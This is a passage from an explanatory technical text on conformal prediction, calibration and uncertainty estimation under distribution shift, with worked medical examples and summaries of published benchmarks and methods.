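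Their theorem says that no method can do essentially better. If inputs never repeat exactly, the expected length of the intervals is at least

the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length that would give average coverage p to someone who knew the true distribution. With c = 1, this is the length of the trivial solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a variant that aims for still higher coverage but sometimes returns an empty set.

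The proof depends on showing that the demand is much stronger than it looks. A method that covers every large subgroup of inputs must also cover every large collection of cases picked out by their outcomes:

1. Take any collection containing at least a share δ of all cases, such as the patients with the most extreme reactions to the drug.
2. Draw up a huge list of patients from the real population, and imagine a second population consisting only of the people on the list. Since no two patients have identical records, the patients with extreme reactions are now a subgroup that one can define by inputs alone, simply by listing their records.
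3. The method has to cover 1 − α of this subgroup, because its guarantee holds for every population.
4. A sample from the list looks the same as a sample from the real population, provided that the list is so long that nobody is likely to appear twice. So the method must cover 1 − α of the extreme cases in the real population too.

If a method misses 4% of all patients, those patients and another 6% together form a group that makes up a tenth of all patients. The method misses 40% of this group, but it is allowed to miss only 5%. To stay within that limit for every group of this size, a method must miss at most 0.5% of patients overall, as the trivial solution does.

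If errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is about 43% longer than a 95% one, and an interval that protects subgroups as small as 1% of patients is about 78% longer than the 95% one. The increase is larger when extreme errors are more common. The intervals are longer even when errors have the same spread for everyone and the plain 95% interval would have covered every subgroup, because the method can't identify such populations.

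### Guarantees for chosen groups

The theorem still allows coverage guarantees for groups specified in advance. If the groups don't overlap, one can run split conformal prediction separately in each. In the blood-pressure example, group A would get narrower intervals and group B wider ones, with at least 90% coverage in both. Each group needs enough held-out patients of its own.

Overlapping groups, like those in multicalibration, are harder to handle. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group that contains the patient and use the largest. This is safe but can give very wide intervals, and it may be impossible to compute when there are many groups. They also examined groups made up of all patients within some distance of a given record. Useful guarantees are possible for these groups if the number of inputs per record is small compared with the number of held-out cases. If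 there are more than twice as many inputs as cases, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee again requires intervals as wide as those of the trivial solution.

Gibbs and colleagues found a more efficient solution. They give each group its own number and set a patient's threshold to the sum of the numbers for the groups they belong to. They choose the numbers to minimise a lopsided penalty. For 90% coverage, a score above the threshold adds 0.9 per unit of distance and a score below it adds 0.1. Raising one group's number slightly therefore lowers the penalty, per unit of increase, by 0.9 for each member of the group whose score is above the threshold and raises it by 0.1 for each member below. These changes balance when one member in ten is above, so at the minimum the threshold covers 90% of every group.

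To extend this to the new patient, Gibbs and colleagues include them in the fit with a trial score, so that the method treats them like everyone else and exchangeability applies. For every group G, they prove

1 − α ≤ P(Y in C(X) | X in G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(X in G)).

The lower bound on coverage requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but the upper bound requires that no scores are tied. With five groups and 1,000 held-out cases, a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets between 90% and 95% coverage. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90%.

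One test used data on violent crime in American communities, with 650 communities for training, 650 held out and 694 for testing. Split conformal prediction reached the 90% coverage target on average but missed it when communities were weighted by the share of residents in a racial group. The paper's method reached the target under all four such weightings. It also improved coverage in communities where a group's share was among the highest 10%, although the guarantee didn't include this. For inputs with only loose requirements, the method still covered too few of the older communities and too many of the richer ones, but it could estimate these errors from the held-out data.

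Later work refines this approach, but the theorem still applies. In simulations with four overlapping groups of irregular shape, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports that a new method and that of Gibbs and colleagues both had accurate coverage in each group, while split conformal prediction did worse. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes the practical aim as keeping the average guarantee while getting close to conditional coverage, or reaching it as the data grow. For a patient, this means that someone must define the group "people like you" before a method can offer coverage for it.

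### Set size

Coverage alone is not sufficient for any decision, because a method can achieve it without providing any information about the patient. A set that contains every possible answer always covers the truth. A method that returns this set at random 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, has 90% coverage even conditional on the input.

Prediction sets should be judged by their size as well as their coverage, just as probabilities should be judged by their informativeness as well as their calibration. In the earlier disease example, the risk is 10% in group A and 50% in group B. Each possible answer can be scored as 1 minus its stated probability. If a model reports the true risks, the scores of the true answers in a large held-out sample are 0.1 for 45% of patients (healthy patients in A), 0.5 for 50% (everyone in B) and 0.9 for 5% (ill patients in A). The threshold for 90%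 coverage is then 0.5, so patients in A get the set "healthy" and patients in B get "ill or healthy", for an average size of 1.5. If a model reports 30% for everyone, the threshold is 0.7 and every patient gets both answers. Both models are calibrated and their sets have at least 90% coverage, but only the more informative model rules out an answer for some patients.

However, we can't tell from the average size which patients the sets miss. The better model's sets cover 95% of patients, and the 5% they miss are exactly the 50 ill patients in group A. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses part of this problem by guaranteeing coverage averaged over groups of answers. The developer chooses the weights for this average, so a rare disease can count as much as a common one.

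Tibshirani and colleagues show that scoring each answer by 1 divided by its true probability (or density) given the inputs produces the smallest sets on average among all methods that guarantee coverage for exchangeable data. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the result explains why a better model gives smaller sets.

Small sets and even coverage can conflict. Suppose errors in predicted blood pressure follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 3 mmHg in group A and 12 mmHg in group B. The shortest intervals with 90% average coverage have an average length of about 23 mmHg, but they cover 97% of A and only 83% of B. Covering 90% of each group raises the average length to about 25 mmHg. The shortest intervals cover less of group B because raising coverage takes more length when patients are less predictable. A hospital that picks the method with the smallest sets may therefore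 get the one that most often misses the true values of its least predictable patients, and an extra 2 mmHg of average length seems worth accepting to avoid this.

### A payoff floor for cautious decisions

A calibrated probability suits someone who wants the best result on average. A prediction set suits someone who wants a result that is acceptable with high probability. Such a person can look up the worst payoff of each action over the answers in the set, and choose the action whose worst payoff is highest. Call this payoff the floor:

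floor = max over actions a of (min over answers y in the set of u(a, y)),

where u(a, y) is the payoff from action a when the answer is y.

Simeone proves that if the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α for the case at hand, the person gets at least the floor with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the floor is the worst payoff over the answers in the set, so the payoff can't be lower when the true answer is one of them.

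Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, with the probabilities and payoffs below.

| | Harmless (70%) | Infection (22%) | Cancer (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Biopsy | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The set "harmless or infection" has 92% coverage. Within this set, the worst payoff is 2 for waiting, 7 for antibiotics and 5 for a biopsy. The cautious doctor therefore prescribes antibiotics and gets at least 7 with probability 92%. A doctor who maximises the average payoff would wait, since waiting has an expected payoff of 7.44 against 6.96 for antibiotics. If the set contained all three conditions, the cautious doctor would order a biopsy and the guaranteed minimum would drop to 5. Adding answers to a set can never raise this minimum, and needlessly large sets can lower it.

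Simeone shows that this kind of user loses nothing by working from the best set, even though a set discards the probabilities. An action's value-at-risk is the highest payoff that it meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The best set contains every answer for which the action with the greatest value-at-risk has a payoff at least that high. By definition, this set has coverage 1 − α, and its floor equals the greatest value-at-risk. In the example, the set is "harmless or infection" and the floor is again 7. The best set depends on the payoffs and need not be the smallest, because it can include an improbable answer without lowering the floor if the chosen action works well for that answer.

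The guarantee limits how often the payoff falls below the floor, but not how far below it falls. If antibiotics for a cancer patient had a payoff of −1,000 instead of 1, the set, the action and the floor would not change. Simeone suggests also looking at the average payoff in the cases that fall below the floor. That average matters more than the floor to a doctor worried about a rare catastrophe.

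These results assume coverage for the case at hand, which conformal prediction can't guarantee. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove similar results for average coverage. Each patient has their own payoff floor, and the payoff reaches that floor for at least a fraction 1 − α of patients overall. If α is below one half and the decision maker knows only the sets and their average coverage, choosing the action with the highest worst-case payoff gives the best protection against an unfavourable population. Relying on prediction sets again loses nothing if the sets are well chosen.

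They also turn the theory into a method. It builds sets from a model's probabilities and a table of payoffs, and then uses held-out cases to adjust a single number until the sets have the required coverage. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poor, but better probabilities give higher floors. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the method achieved higher payoffs at each level of safety than earlier conformal methods. (Whether people who see prediction sets really decide in this way is an empirical question for a later section.)

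The guarantee is still an average over patients. If the sets cover all of group A and 80% of group B, up to one in five patients in B may end up below the floor. Kiyani and colleagues note that one can instead require the guarantee within chosen groups, which would lower the maximum in B to one in ten.

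## Which guarantees can survive a change in the data?

Calibration and coverage depend on both the model and the population. When the population changes, either can fail even if the model stays the same, and whether it does depends on the kind of change. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, half are in group A, with a 10% risk of the disease, and half are in group B, with a 50% risk.

**Covariate shift** changes the mix of inputs but not the risk for a given input. Suppose group B grows to 90% of patients. The average risk becomes 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%. A model that forecasts 30% for everyone used to be calibrated and is now 16 percentage points too low. Forecasts of 10% and 50% stay calibrated, because the risk within each group is the same as before. The blood-pressure intervals that covered everyone in A and 80% of B had 90% coverage, and now have 82%. (Coverage can also rise.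 The sets "healthy" for A and "ill or healthy" for B go from 95% to 99%.)

**Label shift** changes how common each outcome is, but not the inputs typical of each outcome. In an outbreak, for example, more people are ill, but the disease still causes the same symptoms. Suppose the share of patients who are ill rises from 30% to 72%. Before the outbreak, 250 of the 300 ill patients and 250 of the 700 healthy ones belonged to B. If those proportions hold, B grows to 70% of patients, and the old forecasts are far too low, because the risk rises from 10% to 40% in A and from 50% to 86% in B.

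The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change in other ways, often called **concept shift**. If a new variant of the disease raises the risk in A from 10% to 30% and the mix of patients stays the same, the new patients' records look exactly like the old ones, so you can't tell from them that the forecast for A is now a third of the true risk.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A hospital that adopts a model often has outcomes for earlier patients but only records for its new ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, asked when this is enough to work out a model's accuracy on the new patients. If the model could be any classifier, it is enough only when the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the new risk for every input. The proof is short:

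1. If the new risks are determined, one can calculate the error rate for each input and average over the new patients.
2. If they aren't, at least two sets of risks, p and p′, fit everything the hospital knows.
3. Take a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever p is higher than p′ and "ill" wherever p is lower. It makes more errors if p is correct than if p′ is correct.
4. The hospital has the same data in both cases, so no method can give the right error rate in both.

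It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. It doesn't even help to know that the change is either a covariate shift or a label shift. Suppose the hospital notices only that group B has grown from 50% to 70% of its patients:

| | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 38% | 72% |
| Risk in A and B | 10%, 50% | 40%, 86% |
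| Accuracy of calling A healthy and B ill | 62% | 78% |
| Calibration error of forecasting 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.34 |

The last row shows that the problem extends to calibration, because the unlabelled records do not determine how often the event happens. A model that gives each input a different forecast can be calibrated under at most one of two competing sets of risks. Coverage also depends on the outcomes, so it has the same problem.

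Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on the old cases. It then predicts that accuracy on the new data will equal the share of new cases above the same threshold. The method did better than earlier ones on many benchmarks, but it uses only the inputs of the new cases, so in the example it would return a single number, which could be right in at most one column. Garg and colleagues accept that the method must fail for some shifts.

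A few outcomes from the new population would make it much easier to tell covariate shift from label shift. Among 50 new patients, the hospital should expect about 19 to be ill under covariate shift and about 36 under label shift. Unlabelled records can also sometimes rule out an assumption. If B had grown to 90% of patients, label shift alone couldn't explain this, because only 83% would belong to B even if everyone were ill.

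### What covariate shift allows

If the risk for each input stays the same, old outcomes are still informative about new patients, and one only has to correct the mix. The correction uses the density ratio w(x), which is how common input x is among the new patients divided by how common it was among the old. When group B grows from 50% to 90%, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B. For any quantity that depends on a patient's inputs and outcome,

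average over new patients = average over old patients of w(X) × the quantity.

Applying this to illness gives the correct new average, 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 50% = 46%, and requires no new outcome data.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) uses the same weights to recalibrate a model, multiplying each old case's loss by its weight before fitting a correction such as temperature scaling. In an artificial example, ordinary isotonic regression calibrated the model on the old population, but in the new one nearly all the cases with forecasts between 70% and 80% were positive. The weighted version did almost as well as recalibration with labels from the new population, though a model that had learned the true risks would have needed no correction.

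Practitioners have to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell new records from old ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, a record from B is 1.8 times as likely to be new as old, so the classifier's odds give the weight directly.

Weighting fails for kinds of patient who don't appear in the old data, since their weight would be infinite and there are no old outcomes to weight. If they are rare, the estimate depends on a few cases. A rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). For 1,000 old patients with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, this is about 610. If B had made up only 5% of the old patients, it would be about 62.

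*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the coverage guarantee by weighting the held-out cases. The weighted version of split conformal prediction uses the smallest threshold for which the held-out cases with scores at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, where the total includes the new patient's own weight. The ordinary proof relies on each of the n + 1 scores being equally likely to belong to the new patient. Under covariate shift, the probability for case i is instead w(x_i) divided by the sum of all the weights. The proof therefore adds up weights instead of counting cases, and coverage is again at least 1 − α.

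With the earlier standard deviations of blood-pressure error, 3 mmHg in A and 12 mmHg in B, an interval of about ±15 mmHg covers 90% of patients when the groups are equal in size. With weights of 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B, the interval widens to about ±19 mmHg, which covers nearly everyone in A and 89% of B, and therefore 90% of the new population. The interval is infinite if the new patient's own weight is more than a share α of the total weight. This happens with kinds of patients that are very rare in the held-out data.

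Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to create a shift. At a 90% target, ordinary intervals had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between random splits with weighting, as expected from the smaller effective sample.

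This test was favourable, though, because the covariate-shift assumption held by construction and, with only five inputs, the weights were easy to estimate. The weights are much harder to estimate for images or full medical records, and the guarantee holds only if they are exactly right.

### What label shift allows

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the input. If the share of ill patients rises from 30% to 72%, the weight is 0.72/0.3 = 2.4 for illness and 0.28/0.7 = 0.4 for health. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so the method in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses each possible outcome's weight in the test for including it in the prediction set. The threshold therefore differs between outcomes. Coverage is guaranteed for any sample size if the true weights are known. If they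 are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and under a further technical condition.

They also consider calibrating a separate threshold for each outcome, which needs no weights. If the sets cover 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, they cover 90% of any mixture of the two. This makes the sets larger. In the disease example, a sixth of ill patients belong to A, so covering 90% of the ill requires adding "ill" to the sets for A. Every patient then gets the set "ill or healthy", which gives no information about who is ill.

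It may seem odd that anyone can estimate how common a disease has become from records without diagnoses. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, compare two ways of doing it. One uses the errors that a classifier made on the old data. If a classifier calls everyone in B ill, it flagged 5/6 of the ill and 5/14 of the healthy before the shift. Under label shift these rates don't change. If it now flags 70% of patients, the share π who are ill must satisfy

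5/6 × π + 5/14 × (1 − π) = 0.7,

so π = 0.72. The classifier can be inaccurate or miscalibrated, as long as it flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. The constant 30% forecast treats both alike, so it can't be used here.

The other method searches for the weights that make the new inputs most probable, given the model's own probabilities. In their experiments, its mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the first method's, but it can go wrong if the model wasn't calibrated on the old data. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the whole distribution is calibrated and a condition like the one on flagging rates holds, but that class-by-class calibration is not enough. Calibrating a model on old data can therefore help restore its calibration on new data. Once a developer has the weights, the correction multiplies the old odds by their ratio, 2.4/0.4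 = 6, which turns 10% into 40% and 50% into 86%.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use such weights to estimate calibration error on the new data. Of the old patients, 25% received the 50% forecast and were ill. Multiplying this share by the weight of 2.4 gives 60%, the share of new patients who receive the forecast and are ill. Dividing by the 70% of new patients who receive the forecast gives a true risk of 86%, so the forecast is 36 points too low. On several image collections, their estimates were close to the actual calibration error, and closer still with the true weights. But the method gives no way to check that the change is a label shift. If the change in this example were a covariate shift, the method would give a calibration error of 0.34 for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

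The approach also works when the outcome is a quantity. In simulations, *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) found that unweighted 90% intervals covered only 83.9% of cases under the strongest shift, while weighted ones covered 90%. Choi gave the method the true weights, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how well the method would work with estimated weights.

### Small and gradual changes

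Sometimes nobody can say what kind of shift to expect, only that it will probably be small or slow. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a guarantee for this situation. The developer fixes the weights in advance, usually giving more weight to recent cases. If the cases are independent,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (sum over held-out cases of v_i × d_i),

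where v_i is case i's share of the total weight and d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced case i and the one that produces the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it. If the distance grows by at most 0.0001 with each step back in time, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points. If the data changed abruptly 300 cases ago and have been stable since, the loss is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points, however large the change was.

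The bound is too loose to be useful after a large, sudden shift. When group B jumps from 50% to 90% of patients, the distance is 0.4 for every held-out case, and the formula guarantees only about 10% coverage, although the blood-pressure intervals' actual coverage is still 82%. A tighter version of the bound compares the model's errors instead of whole records, so changes in inputs that don't matter for the prediction weaken the guarantee less.

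In a test on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, standard 90% intervals covered 85.2% of the values and weighted intervals covered 89.0%. Also fitting the model with more weight on recent data gave 89.3% coverage, with shorter intervals than the standard method. When the data were shuffled to remove any drift over time, the standard method's coverage was 89.9%, so drift evidently caused the shortfall.

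Unlike estimated density ratios, fixed weights preserve the full guarantee if no shift occurs. But a user who doesn't know the size of the shift can't tell how much coverage has been lost. Giving old cases very little weight makes the bound tighter but the intervals wider and less stable. If no held-out case has any weight, the guarantee always holds, but only because every interval is infinite.

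### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can correct itself without any assumption about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate α_t that determines the width of the next interval:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate and err_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.0005 and narrows the interval slightly. Nine hits cancel out one miss.

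After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

Starting from α_1 = 0.1, this is about 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof relies on α_t not drifting far. If α_t falls below 0, the interval contains every value and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Because α_t stays within a limited range, the long-run ratio of misses to hits must be almost exactly one to nine.

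This works for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, as does Foster and Vohra's method for staying calibrated without knowledge. The two also share a similar weakness. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains that the usual guarantee for each new case is replaced by an average over all predictions. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) objects that this neither ensures coverage at any particular time nor rules out uninformative sets. For example, the earlier trick of returning every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would meet the long-run target.

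Gibbs and Candès's method worked well on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. For some of them, the coverage of intervals with a fixed α strayed far from 90% for long periods, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90%. With a large step size γ, the method reacts quickly but the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow, and with a very small one it hardly adapts at all. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on the method with bounds on coverage over shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift beforehand.

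All of this depends on quick feedback. A stock trader learns the day's volatility the same evening, but a doctor who predicts five-year survival would wait five years for the first correction.

### Multicalibration as protection in advance

Reweighting requires records from the new population, and online adjustment requires outcomes. Multicalibration, which is calibration within each of many specified groups, requires neither. The idea is that if a model's errors average zero in every group, they also average zero in any mixture of the groups:

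average error in the new population = sum over groups of (new share of the group) × (average error in the group).

The constant 30% forecast is on average 20 points too high in A and 20 points too low in B. These errors cancel when the groups are the same size, but when B makes up 90% of the data, the forecast is too low by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points on average. Forecasting 10% in A and 50% in B gives an average error of zero in each group, and therefore in any mix of the two.

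The errors still cancel when groups overlap, provided the density ratio is a sum of numbers attached to the groups a patient belongs to. The same calculation works separately for the patients who received each forecast, so the model stays calibrated as well as right on average.

In 2022, Kim and colleagues developed this into a general result they call universal adaptability. As *HappyMap* (2023) describes it, a multicalibrated model estimates the average outcome in an unseen population about as well as the best reweighting from a chosen class, although reweighting normally requires data from that population. The estimate is good if the class contains the true density ratio. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of prediction and shows when multicalibration itself carries over to the new population.

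The protection covers only the groups that the developer chose. In the earlier example, where smokers in A have an 18% risk and non-smokers 2%, the forecast of 10% becomes 8 points too low if the clinic starts to see only smokers from A. Multicalibration over groups of inputs also doesn't protect against label shift, which changes the risks within the groups. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) therefore defines groups by inputs and outcomes jointly, and connects the result to methods for finding relations that stay the same across several environments.

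### Valid under which shifts?

A prediction set is valid under every shift only if it always contains every possible answer, which makes it useless. If it leaves out an answer for some patients, the new population could consist entirely of patients like them for whom that answer is true.

The problem remains even if the claim is restricted to covariate shift, because such a shift can concentrate the whole population on a single kind of patient. Guaranteeing coverage under every covariate shift therefore means guaranteeing it for every individual input, which no method can usefully do without further assumptions. Likewise, a model calibrated under every covariate shift must report the true risk for each input.

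So "valid under shift" is incomplete until someone names the shifts:

| Class of shifts | What the method needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the mix of inputs seen before | exact density ratios | average coverage |
| Any change in how common known outcomes are | exact outcome weights, or a threshold for each outcome | average coverage |
| Changes in the mix of chosen groups | calibration within each group beforehand | calibration |
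| Small or gradual changes of any kind | weights fixed in advance | coverage minus a penalty for the size of the shift |
| Any change at all | the true answer after each prediction | the long-run share of misses |

Unlabelled data aren't enough to determine which row applies. Podkopaev and Ramdas look at how the data arise, and consider label shift reasonable in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. But a hospital that opens a clinic in a new district may get a different mix of ages and a higher rate of disease at once, in which case neither simple assumption would hold exactly. A developer could still make a limited claim, such as "at least 90% coverage for any mix of these five age groups, provided that patients of the same age have the same distribution of inputs and outcomes as before". A hospital can compare this claim with what it knows about its patients and check the condition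 by following up some of them.

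## How do uncertainty estimates behave when tested on shifted data?

A guarantee holds only for the shifts specified in it, so researchers also test uncertainty estimates directly on shifted data. The simplest way is to corrupt the test data. ImageNet-C, a standard collection, applies noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photos at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so researchers can measure accuracy and calibration at every level. Other tests use natural shifts, where the new data come from a different place, time or source, such as sketches instead of photos. The most extreme tests use inputs that belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Every class the model can predict is wrong for these inputs, so researchers mainly check whether it becomes less confident.

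These tests can answer three different questions: whether calibration holds, whether correct answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones, and whether uncertainty rises when the inputs are unfamiliar. The answers can differ for the same model. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clear photos and 1,000 blurred ones, and its confidence is always either 95% or 60%:

| | Clear photos | Blurred photos |
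|---|---|---|
| Answers at 95% confidence | 800, of which 760 correct | 500, of which 300 correct |
| Answers at 60% confidence | 200, of which 120 correct | 500, of which 50 correct |
| Accuracy | 88% | 35% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.425 |
| AUROC, correct against wrong answers | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blurring the photos makes calibration much worse but leaves the ranking by confidence as good as before. Average confidence drops from 88% to 77.5%, but accuracy drops much further. Confidence is also poor at distinguishing blurred photos from clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.65.

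### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They started with the probabilities of an ordinary neural network and compared them with several alternatives:

- temperature scaling, fitted to unshifted data;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages many runs;
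- an ensemble of ten networks with different random starting values;
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each of the network's weights instead of a single value;
- cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that change only the network's last layer.

The tests covered rotated handwritten digits, corrupted photos from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, newsgroup posts on topics missing from the training data, and 37 million records of online ads in which random values replaced some of the entries.

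Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Good calibration on the original data usually didn't carry over to the shifted data. With temperature scaling, ECE was low on clean and slightly corrupted photos but rose sharply as the corruption became more severe. On the ad data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network. It does poorly under shift because the fitted temperature stays the same when accuracy falls. Snoek and Nado (2020), two of the researchers, wrote in a blog post that the models were "becoming confidently wrong".

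Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Larger single networks did no better under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone. SVI was the best method on the digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger problems, so results on small datasets may not hold on larger ones.

The best method also depended on the test. Ensembles were better calibrated on heavily corrupted photos, but temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions when the CIFAR-10 models were given images of house numbers.

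### Good ranking despite poor accuracy

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied 18 uncertainty estimation methods to the same type of network on ImageNet and corrupted the photos with increasing severity. Accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25%, but the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones stayed almost constant for every method except one designed to spot unfamiliar inputs.

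The two studies don't conflict, because the main result from 2019 concerns calibration and the one from 2024 concerns ranking. The blurred photos show that ranking can stay good while calibration becomes poor. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that ECE stayed low on corrupted ImageNet photos, but they compared calibration only at the mildest level of corruption. Ovadia and colleagues had also found low calibration errors for small shifts.

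Even the ranking result didn't hold when Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10. Ranking deteriorated along with accuracy, and calibration was much less robust. They suggest that ImageNet's training photos are varied enough to prevent the problem. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different network designs. On nine of 13 tasks, the order of the methods on CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to their order on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less.

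Someone who checks a fixed number of the most doubtful answers needs only a good ranking of answers by uncertainty, as does the clinic with a fixed number of appointments. But in the example, a user who accepts only answers at 95% confidence has an error rate of 5% on clear photos and 40% on blurred ones. Choosing a better threshold would require some labelled photos from the new conditions.

### Has calibration under shift improved?

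One remedy is to recalibrate on corrupted data in advance. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, corrupt the calibration photos at several levels of severity and fit a temperature to each level. When a new batch of unlabelled photos arrives, they use the temperature from the level whose average confidence is closest to that of the batch. In one example, they used pixelated photos to calibrate a model for photos with elastic distortion, and the calibration error was lowest at the level with the closest average confidence. A simpler version, which fits one temperature to all the corrupted photos together, did about as well.

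Unlabelled data isn't enough to estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, so this works only if confidence and accuracy are related in much the same way under the new shift as under the chosen corruption.

Newer image models may need less correction. Hekler and colleagues, who found that current models tend to be underconfident on ordinary photos, also tested them under shift. The ECE of older models rose on shifted data, as in the 2019 benchmark, but the ECE of newer models was often lower than on the original data. This may be partly because a drop in accuracy can cancel out underconfidence. ConvNeXt's average confidence on ordinary photos was about nine points below its accuracy. If a shift lowered its accuracy by that much and left its confidence unchanged, the average gap would disappear. A larger drop would make the model overconfident, so a low ECE on one shifted dataset doesn't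 show that confidence follows accuracy in general.

A larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), covers 420 models, some trained from scratch and others fine-tuned from large pretrained models, in part to check whether findings about one kind apply to the other.

Another approach changes the training itself. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observe that calibration error is lowest early in training, and that further training adds a little accuracy but makes the model much more overconfident. Their method saves an early copy of the model and continues training with two extra penalties. One grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the early copy. The other compares the model's probabilities with ones based on how closely each example resembles the typical member of each class, as represented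 inside the early copy.

They tested this on Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and then giving it other multiple-choice questions. Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option. (Confidence that a language model states in its text is a matter for a later section.)

| Test questions | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, new method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
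|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (as in training) | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

The method cuts calibration error by roughly half or more on all four datasets. But its error on CommonsenseQA is still more than seven times its error on ARC-Easy, so good calibration on familiar questions again doesn't guarantee good calibration on other datasets. The change of dataset alone doesn't explain the higher error, since calibration on SciQ, where the model remains accurate, is almost as good as on ARC-Easy.

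Xie and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on corrupted photos. Their method had a lower ECE than most of the alternatives at every level of corruption. It helped much less with detecting photos of unfamiliar classes, raising the AUROC by only 1.3 percentage points on average over ordinary training.

### How much change could a prediction withstand?

Uncertainty is hard to estimate under shift because nobody knows how far the new data differ from the old. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) avoid this problem by asking how much the probabilities could change before the model's answer changed. They count a prediction as reliable if it would stay the same under a large change, however large the actual change is.

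Their method applies to models that assign a probability p(c, x) to each combination of a class c and a record x. They mix the model's distribution with a share ε of any other distribution, and look for the smallest ε that could change the answer. This turns out to be

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ = p(predicted class, x) − p(runner-up, x).

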